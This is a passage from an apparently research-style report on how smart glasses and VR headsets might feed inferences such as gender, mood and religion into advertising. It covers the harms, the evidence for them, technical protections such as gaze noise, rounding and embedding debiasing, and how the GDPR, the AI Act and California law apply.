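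The content of a picture may reach the advertising system even if the picture itself does not. Suppose a wearer looks at a supermarket shelf and asks which nappies fit a newborn. The question and the answer both mention nappies, and both are part of an interaction that Meta can use for ads.

Posting a video may also reveal a wearer's interests. In answers about its glasses, Meta (2026) says that photos and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them, and that anything shared on its apps is treated like other posts. In its hiking example, Meta says it might also learn of the interest from a reel, a short video posted on its platforms. A reel filmed with the glasses could presumably reveal the same interest.

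#### Gaze data from Meta's headsets

Meta (2025) states in its privacy policy for headsets and glasses that it may use information from its virtual-reality products for ads. This includes using a person's profile and activity, such as which apps they use, to display ads and sponsored content in the headset. Meta gives other purposes for gaze data from the Quest Pro: sharper pictures where the wearer is looking, interaction with virtual objects and more realistic avatars.

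Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) says that the headset deletes images of the eyes after processing them and continually overwrites the gaze directions. If wearers agree to share additional data, Meta also collects information about how they use the headset, including eye tracking, to "personalise" their experiences. The notice does not mention advertising, so it is unclear whether Meta may use this information for ads. When the Quest Pro came out in 2022, Gizmodo called such wording typical of targeted advertising and wrote that Meta executives had been explicit about this possibility. This is evidence that Meta was interested in using eye tracking for ads, but not that it did so.

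Apps from other companies can receive gaze directions in real time if the wearer gives permission. Meta restricts what developers may do with this data but acknowledges that it does not control how an app uses, stores or shares it. Some apps may also read an advertising ID, a number that helps advertisers recognise the same device. Meta's rules allow developers to combine this number with their own data about users, but not with what Meta calls Device User Data.

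If gaze data fall into that category, a developer is not allowed to attach the advertising ID to them. But the rule would be hard to enforce. Once an app turns a gaze recording into the label "woman, 25 to 34", the label looks like any other entry in the developer's customer records. Meta would have to inspect the developer's software or servers to find out where it came from.

#### Google, Apple and Snap

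Google's promise not to use Gemini's camera images for ad targeting is clearer. But as Pogorelec describes it, the promise covers the images and does not by itself determine what Google may do with the spoken question or Gemini's answer, which could contain much of the same information.

When the Vision Pro went on sale in 2024, Apple stated that the headset does not share where the wearer looks with apps, websites or Apple itself, and that apps receive only the wearer's selections. An advertiser could still count taps on an ad, but not glances at it.

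Snap has told users of My AI, the chatbot in its phone app, that it may use what they share to personalise ads. Meta has a similar position on chatbot conversations. Snap's statement does not show how it treats recordings from Specs, its new glasses, which collect very different data from My AI.

#### What companies are known to do

Meta says it uses AI conversations and virtual-reality activity for ads. Researchers have shown that programs can sometimes infer gender, emotion or habits from wearable sensors, but there is no public evidence that Meta, Google, Apple or Snap uses such inferences for ads. Outsiders would find this use hard to detect, because an ad for running shoes looks the same whether the system chose it based on a search, a conversation or a glance at a shop window.

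*Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accused Meta of selling glasses suited to invading the privacy of wearers and bystanders. They asked the company for more information and gave it until 25 November to reply. The letter makes a general accusation about privacy, so it is not evidence that Meta uses gaze or footage for ads.

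### Harms and the evidence for them

#### Revealing what someone conceals

People may hide a trait because they fear how others will treat them. Jarin and colleagues point out that members of marginalised groups often conceal their gender, age or body measurements in virtual reality, even when choosing an avatar. A game that infers gender from movement could detect what a player has chosen to hide. Targeted ads could then reveal it to anyone who sees the screen, such as a relative who notices a series of ads for pregnancy tests.

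The strongest recent allegations about smart glasses concern people viewing the footage. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that users are suing Meta, alleging that their glasses recorded intimate or sensitive footage of them and exposed it to paid reviewers abroad. If the allegations are true, the disclosure is serious, but it did not require software to infer anything about the users. No comparable public case exists in which an ad based on wearable sensor data revealed a secret.

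#### Exclusion and higher prices

Advertising can exclude people even if nobody intends it to. For *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job ads on Facebook and gave them all the same target audience. Facebook's software still showed ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female. The software predicts who is likely to respond, which is the third step in the chain above.

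More sensor data could make such predictions more accurate and so increase the imbalance. A woman who never sees a job ad also cannot know she missed it. Some laws, covered in the section on data protection and AI law, restrict this kind of advertising.

Online shops have also varied prices or search results between customers. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) compared what real users saw on 16 shopping and travel websites and found some form of personalisation on nine. These sites relied on ordinary web data such as accounts, browsers and purchase histories. A shop could do the same with inferred attributes, for example by showing more expensive products first to customers it believed were rich or in a hurry. But nobody has documented a shop using data from glasses this way.

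#### Appeals timed to a vulnerable mood

A live system could wait until someone seems lonely or exhausted before showing an ad for gambling, alcohol or a loan. Even slightly better timing might matter, since the person may have resisted the same offer that morning.

In 2017, the newspaper The Australian described an internal Facebook document, prepared for advertisers, about identifying when teenagers felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it had never used the research to target ads and offered no tool for targeting people by their emotional state. The episode shows that a large platform had studied its users' moods and discussed them with a potential customer, but not that anyone timed ads to those moods.

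Virtual reality could make advertisements more distressing. Jarin and colleagues describe an advertiser who infers that someone is afraid of heights and then stages a virtual fall from a building. In their experiment, which had only 20 participants, body motion predicted fear of heights with F1 scores of 59% to 81%, depending on the type of app. The fall scenario comes from the literature on shock advertising, and the researchers did not test whether it would sell products.

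Inaccuracy offers only partial protection. If a program wrongly classifies a cheerful person as sad, the badly timed ad probably does little harm. But an advertiser can profit even when most of its guesses are wrong, and the risk falls on the people it identifies correctly.

#### Treatment based on a wrong guess

In the example with 10,000 wearers, 1,900 people are given a wrong label. If the label is "likes hiking", they see some irrelevant ads for boots. An insurer that uses the label "drinks heavily" to set prices would charge them more for a habit they don't have. The same program can therefore be accurate enough for targeting ads but indefensible for pricing insurance.

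Wearables can introduce their own errors into a profile. When a guest uses a Quest Pro through its owner's account with eye tracking turned on, Meta may process the guest's eye data too, and a profile built from that account could describe two people as one. Glasses can record a carer buying someone else's medicine, which a profile could wrongly link to the carer's own health. Because Facebook records what other people tell its AI about a user, a friend's mistaken remark could become part of that user's profile.

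Neumann and colleagues' evidence suggests that errors are common in ordinary ad profiles, but it doesn't measure how often they cause serious harm, which depends on how the labels are later used. People may be able to correct a wrong label if they can see it, but someone who gets a worse offer because of one usually sees only the offer.

### The case for personalised ads

Meta argues that personalisation shows people more of what interests them. A hiker probably finds an ad for boots more useful than one for a random product. A small company selling left-handed tools may be able to afford ads only if it can target left-handed people, who might otherwise never hear of it. Ads also help pay for free services.

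In Meta's example, however, the AI doesn't need to guess anything secret, because the person has told it about hiking and could reasonably expect a recommendation. A wearer who asks for a quiet restaurant also benefits if the assistant knows they are vegetarian, and they can tell it themselves. The argument for personalization is weaker when the assistant guesses the wearer's mood without their knowledge and they cannot correct the guess.

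Meta points to its controls, such as ad preferences, but some people can avoid sharing data more easily than others. Engadget notes that an AI that describes its user's surroundings can particularly benefit people who are blind or have low vision. They may use it all day to read letters, labels and signs. The people who gain most from the feature therefore also reveal the most about themselves, and giving it up is a poor option for them.

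### What people in the United States and Germany think

In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) asked people how they felt about augmented reality that tracks their eyes. The main surveys had 525 participants in each country, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants read short scenarios in which a device inferred one of 11 attributes, including stress, alertness, gender, body mass index and sexual preference.

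The researchers varied the device (glasses or a smartphone), how long a company kept the data, who received them, and whether the use seemed helpful. In one helpful scenario, an assistant gave the wearer cues to improve their work. In the less helpful version, it observed and reported on their activity. Another 48 people in each country had rated how beneficial or harmful the uses seemed, so that the analysis could account for these perceptions.

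Participants were generally concerned once they knew what their eye movements might reveal. They were less comfortable with inferences about sexual preference and identity than with those about alertness and stress. They were more comfortable when the use benefited them, and less so when other people could see the data. Germans were more concerned than Americans. Whether the device was a pair of glasses or a phone made no clear difference. The length of storage had no consistent effect, although participants often preferred a short period.

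People were uncomfortable with the kind of access that human reviewers have to pictures from glasses. Automated targeting might bother them less because no person has to look at the data, but it can still affect which jobs or prices they see. People also minded inferences about stress less than many other inferences, although stress is one of the most useful for timing an ad to a vulnerable moment.

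Participants responded to imagined situations and may behave differently when a free app asks for permission. Prolific participants are used to answering questions about themselves for money, so they may be more relaxed about sharing data than the general public. The differences between scenarios are more informative than the overall level of concern, because the same kind of participant responded to each version.

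## Technical protections and what they cost

Engineers can protect wearers by keeping the camera from recording, by altering the picture on the glasses, by limiting the data that apps receive, or by removing information from data that a company stores. Most of these methods also make the device less useful. Most studies of gaze protection test whether a program can still recognise a person, so they provide little evidence about whether it can still guess gender, mood or habits.

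### Covering, scrambling or editing the picture

A closed shutter protects the scene completely because the camera records no images to analyse, but it is hard to know when to close it. *PrivacEye* (Steil, Koelle and colleagues, 2019) describes a head-mounted eye tracker with a motorised shutter that covered the outward camera in private situations. While the shutter was open, software assessed the situation from the scene and the wearer's eye movements. Once the shutter closed, the software had to determine whether to reopen it from eye movements alone.

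The researchers tested the software on about 70 hours of recordings from 17 people, who had rated how appropriate a camera was in each situation. After training on other recordings of the same wearer, it was right about 73% of the time. For people outside the training data, it did no better than always guessing the most common answer. It was also poor at detecting password entry, which lasts only a few seconds. Protecting the scene also required the eye camera to keep running, which meant collecting data about the wearer's eyes.

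Another idea is to film the eyes with a lensless camera, which replaces the lens with a thin patterned layer. People cannot make out an eye in the image, but a program may still use it. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, simulated such images from ordinary eye pictures of 36 people. Given labelled examples of each person, a program identified the right person in 96.7% of the lensless images and 97.7% of the ordinary ones. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

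The program may have relied on the position and brightness of the picture rather than the eyes themselves, since six numbers describing these were enough to identify people 95.5% of the time. The training and test images shared recording conditions, so accuracy could be lower after someone takes the headset off and puts it back on. Vimalkanth and Mitra used one known optical pattern throughout, and a secret pattern that differs between cameras might protect people better. Even with these limitations, an image that looks like a blur can still identify someone.

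#### Hiding what the wearer considers private

Glasses can also record normally and hide parts of the picture afterwards. In *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had ten people wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and mark what they wanted hidden. Some people marked the address labels on parcels, while others didn't mind showing unopened packages. One wanted their hands hidden when they cracked their knuckles, which they considered a bad habit.

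EgoVeil learns such preferences as follows:

1. It divides a frame into regions, such as a screen or a label.
2. A vision-language model describes what each region reveals, without knowing the wearer's preferences.
3. The system retrieves up to three similar regions that the wearer has judged before.
4. Another model scores the options of hiding and keeping the region. If the scores are close, the system asks the wearer.

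Averaged over the ten wearers, EgoVeil hid 84.4% of the regions they wanted hidden. Its precision was 58.0%, so about four in ten of the regions it hid could have stayed visible. It also needs many examples of each wearer's preferences. On the last fifth of each person's clips, it found only 25.1% of the private regions when it had no record of that person's preferences, and 92.2% when it had all their earlier preferences. These tests assume that the wearer had confirmed every earlier decision, which few people would have the patience to do.

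To measure how much useful information the protection removes, Wang and Zhang asked two AI models 150 questions about the videos, such as where the wearer had put their phone. Hiding the private regions lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 42.7% for one model (ten fewer correct answers) and from 55.3% to 52.0% for the other (five fewer). The system is also too slow to run live, so they edited the recordings later.

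EgoVeil hides what wearers consider private, but a program may be able to infer personal traits from other details. Someone who doesn't know that their hands can reveal their gender has no reason to hide them. *VeilLens* (2026) describes a more direct approach for images that people are about to share. The software looks for clues that a vision-language model could use, replaces them with generated content, and checks what a model can still infer. Video would be harder to protect this way, since a clue missed in one frame could reveal what was hidden in all the others.

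### Processing the picture on the glasses

An AI model can answer questions about a scene without receiving the picture. In SAGE, a system that Li and colleagues ran on real glasses, the glasses turn the picture into lists of numbers and alter them to hide private facts, such as the wearer's location or income. The glasses then compress the numbers and send them to a phone or server, where a language model answers the wearer's question.

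The altering step comes from an earlier method called TGAP. SAGE's contribution is to make it cheaper to run, mainly by starting from a smaller picture and sending less data:

| | No protection | TGAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts recovered | 48.2% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Wearer's questions answered correctly | 59.3% | 60.8% | 52.1% |
| Data sent per picture | 230 kB | 230 kB | 8 kB |
| Processing time on the glasses | Not reported | 16.0 s | 9.7 s |
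| Temperature rise | Not reported | 8.0 °C | 6.2 °C |

TGAP reduced the recovery of private facts by nine percentage points without making the answers worse. Compared with TGAP, SAGE reduced the recovery of private facts by a further 12%, but it also reduced correct answers by 14%, so it may simply lose detail of every kind. The privacy scores also varied by six or seven points between three random divisions of the data.

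Even with SAGE, someone could recover a third of the private facts by asking the language model for them. A program trained on the altered numbers might recover more. A wearer who asks what a sign says would also wait nearly ten seconds before the phone or server could start on the answer.

### What apps receive

A headset maker can give apps images of the eyes, gaze directions or neither. Apple withheld both when the Vision Pro went on sale in 2024. Meta lets apps receive gaze directions if the wearer gives permission, but the Quest Pro does not pass on eye images, according to *Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality* (Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues, 2024). Magic Leap 2 gives developers both gaze directions and eye images. Makers can change these rules with a software update.

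Withholding gaze data from an app prevents it from using that data to guess the wearer's gender, but also rules out some useful features. A game cannot let players aim with their eyes, and a social app cannot make an avatar look at the person the wearer is looking at. The operating system could provide some of these features itself, as the Vision Pro's does when it highlights the button the wearer is looking at, but then developers have to wait for the headset's maker to build them.

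Permissions let wearers choose whether to share their data. For *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2019), Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues surveyed 124 people, mostly young and highly educated. Most were willing to share eye data for hands-free control of a device, but most were unwilling to share it if a service could infer their gender, race or sexual preference. A simple yes-or-no permission cannot satisfy both wishes, because the gaze data used to move a pointer can also be used to guess gender.

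A platform can also pass on a less precise gaze direction. Vimalkanth and Mitra divided the field of view into 128 cells and replaced each estimated gaze direction with the centre of its cell. A program could then identify the person from 38.1% of readings, down from 72.6%. The average gaze error rose only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees.

The loss of accuracy looks small because the estimates were already imprecise. Each cell is 7.5 degrees high and about 5.6 degrees wide, so rounding would cause an average error of about 2.5 degrees even with a perfect eye tracker, which is more than the 1.5-degree median error of the first Aria glasses. Gaze data with that much rounding error would be good enough to select a large button, but not to tell which line of a page someone is reading.

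### Differential privacy

Adding random noise makes an individual harder to single out, and differential privacy is a way to state how much protection the noise guarantees. Suppose a researcher publishes the average fixation length of a group that may include Alice. The result should be almost equally likely whether or not her data are in the database. Formally, a program M is ε-differentially private if

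Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and any two databases D and D′ that differ in at most one entry, here all of Alice's data. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, Alice's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if each entry is a single gaze reading instead of a whole person. During a fixation, successive readings are nearly identical, so averaging them removes much of the noise. Suppose a tracker takes 120 readings a second and the system adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 degrees to each. A fixation of a quarter of a second contains 30 readings, and the noise in their average is only

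3 / √30 ≈ 0.55 degrees

The same problem appears in the formula, because the values of ε add up when a system releases several results about the same thing. If each reading has ε = 0.1, the 30 readings together have ε = 3, which allows a result to become about 20 times as likely. A ten-minute session contains 72,000 readings. To keep the total ε small, the system would have to add so much noise that the pointer would be useless.

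Steil and colleagues therefore added noise to summaries of the data. Ten men and ten women read a comic, an online newspaper and a textbook in virtual reality. The researchers summarised each 30-second window with 52 measures of fixations, saccades, blinks and pupil size. After adding the noise, they trained one program to guess the reader's gender and another to recognise the type of document, which a reading assistant might need.

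At ε = 15, the gender guesses were hardly better than the chance level of 54%. The other program still recognised the document about 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to around 70% when the researchers trained it on clean data and added noise only to the test data. In that setup, gender accuracy was below chance at ε = 20.

This shows that noise can hide one attribute while leaving some information about another. But a reading assistant that mistakes the type of document 30% to 45% of the time would be annoying to use. The formal guarantee is also extremely weak, because e^15 is about 3.3 million. The evidence that gender was hidden is that one type of classifier failed to find it in data from 20 people. A better classifier with more training data might find it.

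### Protecting gaze as it streams

An app that uses gaze as a pointer needs a new gaze direction for every frame, so it can't use 30-second summaries. Wilson and colleagues tested changes that a headset could make to each reading before passing it to the app: adding noise, rounding it to a coarse grid, or replacing it with a weighted average of recent readings (smoothing). They also tried updating the direction less often, but this did little to prevent recognition.

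In their first experiment, Wilson and colleagues had 26 people make sandwiches in virtual reality while wearing a Quest Pro. From 90 seconds of unprotected gaze data, a program recognised the right person 67.3% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. The researchers report that protection can lower recognition to 14.1%.

The researchers measured the protection's downside in a second experiment, in which 18 people aimed at approaching targets with their eyes. The recordings were only about 30 seconds long, and recognition without protection was 48.6%. If the 14.1% comes from this game, it should be compared with 48.6% rather than 67.3%, which means the protection reduced recognition by less than it seems.

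When players fired by keeping their eyes on a target for half a second, strong noise or rounding significantly reduced the number of targets they destroyed. The loss was smaller when they fired by looking at a target and pinching their fingers. Players still rated the game as easy to use with strong rounding or smoothing, but only eight people tried smoothing.

Smoothing also makes the pointer lag behind the eye. The strongest setting averages 150 readings, giving the most weight to the newest. With weights that increase steadily, the average reading is about a third of the window old. At 72 readings a second, this is

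(150 / 3) / 72 ≈ 0.7 seconds

That may be acceptable in a menu but would be frustrating in a fast game.

*Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) describes a neural network designed to preserve the general shape of eye movements while removing details that distinguish one person from another. The network compresses a short stretch of gaze data into 32 numbers, adds noise to them, and reconstructs a gaze path from the result. Compression discards some of the distinguishing details, and the noise obscures others.

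They tested this on 105 people who followed a dot on a screen in front of a laboratory eye tracker:

| | People recognised |
|---|---|
| Original gaze data | 81.9% |
| Compressed and reconstructed, no added noise | 34.3% |
| With moderate noise | 14.3% |
| With strong noise | 10.5% |
| Random guessing | about 1% |

Most of the protection came from compression alone. With strong noise, the gaze position was off by about one degree, similar to the normal error of many consumer eye trackers. Another program could still predict gaze 60 milliseconds ahead, and its average error fell from 1.82 to 1.41 degrees. However, its predictions became slightly worse during fixations, which make up most of the data. Brief saccades and small fixations also became harder to distinguish, so the altered data would be poorly suited to medical tests that depend on them.

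The method changes where the eyes point but not when they move, so a person's reaction time can remain in the data. This may help explain why recognition was still about ten times as accurate as random guessing.

Neither experiment tested whether gender could be guessed from the altered data. The changes might well hide it to some extent, because the measures that worked best for Haria and colleagues depend on the eye's highest speed, which smoothing and compression would blur. But gender can remain easy to guess even when recognition fails, because identifying one person among 105 takes many small details, while guessing gender may take only one or two.

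### Removing gender from stored embeddings

The embeddings that a system stores to recognise wearers can also reveal their gender. Khan and colleagues tested four ways to remove this information without retraining the model:

- **IVE** removes the parts of the embedding most closely linked to gender.
- **HSIC** reduces the statistical dependence between the embedding and gender.
- **PASS** makes gender harder to predict while trying to preserve the distances between embeddings.
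- **AED** rebuilds the embedding while a competing network tries to find gender in it.

The table shows how often a new classifier could still guess gender from the embeddings of EyeKnowYouToo, the model that had revealed the most:

| Dataset | Majority baseline | No removal | IVE | HSIC | PASS | AED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GazeBase | 53.1% | 77.8% | 74.8% | 75.7% | **69.9%** | 71.5% |
| GazeBaseVR | 53.5% | 65.5% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 62.3% | **54.4%** |
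| VR Privacy | 57.3% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 69.2% | 64.2% | **63.3%** |

PASS worked best on GazeBase. The model recognised people as well as before, with its equal error rate (the error rate when the rates of false rejection and false acceptance are equal) still at 8.77%. But PASS removed only about a third of the classifier's advantage over always guessing the most common class.

IVE and AED removed nearly all of the advantage on GazeBaseVR, but IVE and HSIC made gender easier to guess on the small VR Privacy dataset. Some of these differences are probably noise. For example, IVE works by discarding information, yet the recognition error rate on GazeBaseVR fell from 7.3% to 5.4% when it was applied. A company would have to test a method on its own model and users before relying on it.

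#### Why gender is sometimes hard to remove

Khan and colleagues argue that how the information is arranged in an embedding matters more than how accurately a classifier can initially guess gender. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, like a position on a map. If men are mostly in the north and women in the south, and people of each gender are spread from east to west, deleting the north–south coordinate removes gender and keeps much of what distinguishes individuals. But if the north–south coordinate also distinguishes people of the same gender, deleting it makes them harder to tell apart.

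The results for voice fit this explanation. Gender was very easy to guess from the embeddings of one voice model, but AED reduced the accuracy of those guesses from 86.1% to 52.1% and raised the recognition error only from 0.90% to 0.97%. In one typing model, by contrast, IVE reduced gender accuracy from 63.5% to 55.4% but raised the recognition error from 12.2% to 44.7%, which made the model almost useless, since chance alone would give an error rate of 50%.

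But the typing results are less clear-cut than Khan and colleagues suggest. On the same model, AED reduced gender accuracy to 53.4% and raised the recognition error only to 13.0%. Gender and identity could therefore be separated at least partly in that model, but IVE did this poorly.

Even perfect removal of gender information protects only the stored embedding. If the company also keeps the original gaze recording, it can infer gender by running another model on that recording.

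### When another stream gives the same answer

Altering gaze data to hide a wearer's gender would achieve very little if the app also received an ordinary sound recording, because the voice is an even better clue. So is the wearer's height, which the position of a headset can reveal. Khan and colleagues compared two typing models with and without a motion sensor. Adding the sensor improved recognition but also made gender slightly easier to guess, by 1.6 percentage points in one model and 2.8 in the other.

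The data that a protection removes can itself identify people. Vimalkanth and Mitra rounded gaze directions to the centres of cells and also examined the remainder, the part that rounding removes, which a device might keep for calibration. The remainder alone identified people 62.1% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the rounded direction. An app that obtained both could add them to recover the original direction exactly.

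Side effects of a device's normal operation can also reveal information that the maker withholds from apps, so an app without access to gaze data may still learn something about the wearer's gaze. The streaming experiments tested recognition from gaze alone, so they do not show how well the same protections would work on a headset that also records its wearer's voice, hands and movements.

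## What data protection and AI law covers

EU law protects some inferred attributes regardless of the data they came from. A company needs a much stronger justification to infer from someone's recordings that they are Muslim than to infer that they are a woman or in a bad mood. For gender and mood, the rules depend mainly on which sensor supplied the data and how the company uses the inference. In the United States, California counts inferences as personal information, while Illinois's biometric law covers only certain scans of the body.

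### Inferences under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes a label such as "woman, 25 to 34" in someone's account, even if the label is wrong. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their health, interests, behaviour or movements.

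Profiling is legal if the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) has one of six legal bases. The two that matter most for advertising are the person's consent and the controller's "legitimate interests", which count only if the person's interests do not override them. A controller also may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, so a company that collects gaze data to move a pointer is not thereby entitled to guess the wearer's gender from it.

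Article 9 sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company may process these only under narrow exceptions, and the most relevant here is explicit consent. Gender, age, mood, personality and income are not on the list. An eye camera produces special-category data when it recognises the wearer's iris to unlock a headset, but not merely by estimating the wearer's gender.

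#### When ordinary data reveal something sensitive

In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the names of officials' spouses and partners counts as processing special-category data. Lithuanian law required certain officials to declare their interests, and an authority published parts of the declarations online, including these names. A partner's name is not on the Article 9 list, but readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

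Two later rulings make it harder to argue that a guess is too uncertain for Article 9 to apply. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it ruled that the data in a customer's online order of pharmacy medicines is health data even if the medicine is only probably for that customer. By the same reasoning, a company that labels a wearer "chronically ill" after seeing a pill box would struggle to avoid the rule by arguing that the pills might be vitamins.

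Read broadly, these rulings could make almost all first-person video special-category data, since a few hours of footage will usually show something related to health or religion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes a narrower view in its guidance on video cameras. It treats footage as special-category data only if someone processes it to deduce such attributes. On this view, storing a video of a mosque is ordinary processing unless someone also runs a program to guess religion from it.

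A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would have limited most of the GDPR's Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive attribute directly. The Commission dropped this change from the version it published in November 2025.

### What the Digital Services Act and the AI Act add

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special-category data, even with the user's consent. Platforms also may not use profiling to target ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. An "online platform" is a service that spreads its users' content to the public, such as Instagram, so an assistant that answers only its wearer might not qualify. The rules also exempt most small companies.

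The AI Act's rules on emotion and categorisation, by contrast, apply only to guesses made from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, to include data from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics even if that data cannot identify anyone. Eye movements seem to fit this definition, but a picture of the street in front of the wearer does not.

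Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned companies from using biometric data to sort people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It has also banned them from inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

| Inferred attribute | Special category under the GDPR | Platforms may not use it for profiled ads | AI Act bans inferring it from biometric data |
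|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | No | No |
| Age | No | No, apart from the rule on minors | No |
| Personality, income | No | No | No |
| Mood | Only if it reveals something about health | Only if it reveals something about health | Only at work and in education |
| Health | Yes | Yes | No |
| Religion, race, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act classifies other emotion recognition as high-risk, so providers must assess risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* reports that the Commission proposed to postpone core rules for high-risk systems. The proposal set 2 December 2027 as the latest date for this kind of system, so whether the duties already apply depends on the final amendment. A simpler duty, to tell people when an emotion recognition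 or biometric categorisation system is analysing them, was also due from August 2026, and the proposal did not postpone it.

### Gender inferred from gaze

None of the three laws outright bans a headset app from guessing adult users' gender from their gaze directions and using the guess to choose their ads.

The app would almost certainly need consent, though, because it reads data from the user's device. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for this unless it is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. According to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium of regulators' positions, this rule covers internet-connected glasses. A game that players aim with their eyes needs gaze data for aiming, but not for guessing the player's gender.

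The GDPR leads to a similar result. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, the Court found that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect personalised ads without their consent, so the company's legitimate interests were not enough to justify them. In 2025, it considered a French railway company's practice of making customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying tickets. The Court found that a company does not need a customer's title to sell them a ticket, and pointed to the risk of discrimination based on gender identity. An app that secretly infers users' gender would have a weaker case than the railway, which asked customers for their title openly.

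It is unclear whether the program would be high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", which could cover gender because EU equality law protects people from discrimination based on sex. But the explanatory text at the start of the Act refers to the attributes in Article 9 of the GDPR, which do not include gender.

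Using someone's inferred gender can also be illegal, even when inferring it is legal. EU law bans sex discrimination in access to employment, and the AI Act lists systems that target job ads as high-risk. Both apply regardless of how the gender information was obtained. In a non-binding 2025 judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by gender when showing job ads.

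### Mood used to time an ad

Suppose glasses infer from an eye camera that the wearer is sad, and an app responds with an ad for online gambling. The AI Act would ban the emotion recognition if an employer had issued the glasses to monitor its staff's moods, but it contains no such ban for a customer at home.

Two other rules might still make the ad illegal. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. EU consumer law bans traders from exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A gambling ad timed to a bereavement could plausibly break the second rule, but an ad for chocolate on a dull afternoon almost certainly would not. Most cases would fall between these, and a regulator would have to prove that the company chose the moment because of the person's mood.

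An app that infers mood from eye data needs consent to read that data, and explicit consent if the mood data reveal something about health. One sad evening probably does not, but three months of sad evenings might suggest depression. If so, a platform could not use the mood data for ads based on profiling, even with consent.

The AI Act's emotion rules also leave gaps:

- They do not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so waiting until someone is exhausted before offering them a loan would not count as emotion recognition.
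- They do not cover a mood inferred only from the wearer's surroundings or from what they type. EMOShip, which combined the scene with an image of the eye, would fall under the rules because of the eye image.
- It is uncertain whether they cover head movement, the strongest single signal in egoEMOTION. Movement is a behavioural characteristic, so it probably counts.

Doubts about whether software can recognise emotions at all do not exempt a system, since the Act's definition depends on the system's purpose.

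### Religion inferred from first-person video

In the invented log of a wearer's week, the glasses recorded 40 minutes in a mosque on a Friday. If a company concludes from this that the wearer is Muslim, Article 9 of the GDPR applies. The company would need the wearer's explicit consent to use that conclusion for advertising, and a platform could not use it for profiled ads even with consent. The same protection applies if the conclusion is wrong, for example if the wearer is an electrician who was there to repair the lights.

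The AI Act bans inferring religion or race from a person's body, so the ban probably does not apply when the clue to the wearer's religion is a building. In EgoPrivacy, AI models guessed the wearer's race from video in which the hands were an important clue. A company that analysed hands for this purpose would probably be violating the ban.

Advertising groups based on people's interests are harder to classify. A company might show ads for halal food to everyone who visits a mosque each Friday without ever storing the word "Muslim". After C-184/20, it would be risky to treat this as ordinary data, because anyone can infer religion from the visits. If the group were people who looked at halal products in a supermarket, the link to religion would be weaker, but no Court ruling settles how weak the link must be for the data to count as ordinary.

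How long the company keeps the log also matters. In another case against Meta, the Court ruled in 2024 that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for targeted ads without limiting how long it uses the data or which types it uses. A company that kept years of mosque visits, meals and shopping trips for advertising would have trouble complying, even if each entry looked harmless.

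### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a wearer's protection depends largely on where they live.

California's consumer privacy act counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or psychological trends. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a company what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, even those the company generated itself. Wearers could therefore ask a covered company to show them any gender, mood or religion it has inferred about them.

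People have less control over what happens to their data next. Adults can tell a company to stop selling their data or sharing it for advertising across different businesses, but the company does not have to ask permission first. The right to deletion covers information collected "from the consumer", which arguably excludes the company's own guesses, so a wearer might get a gaze recording deleted but not the label inferred from it. People can also limit the use of sensitive information, such as religion or health, but only if the company uses it to infer characteristics about them.

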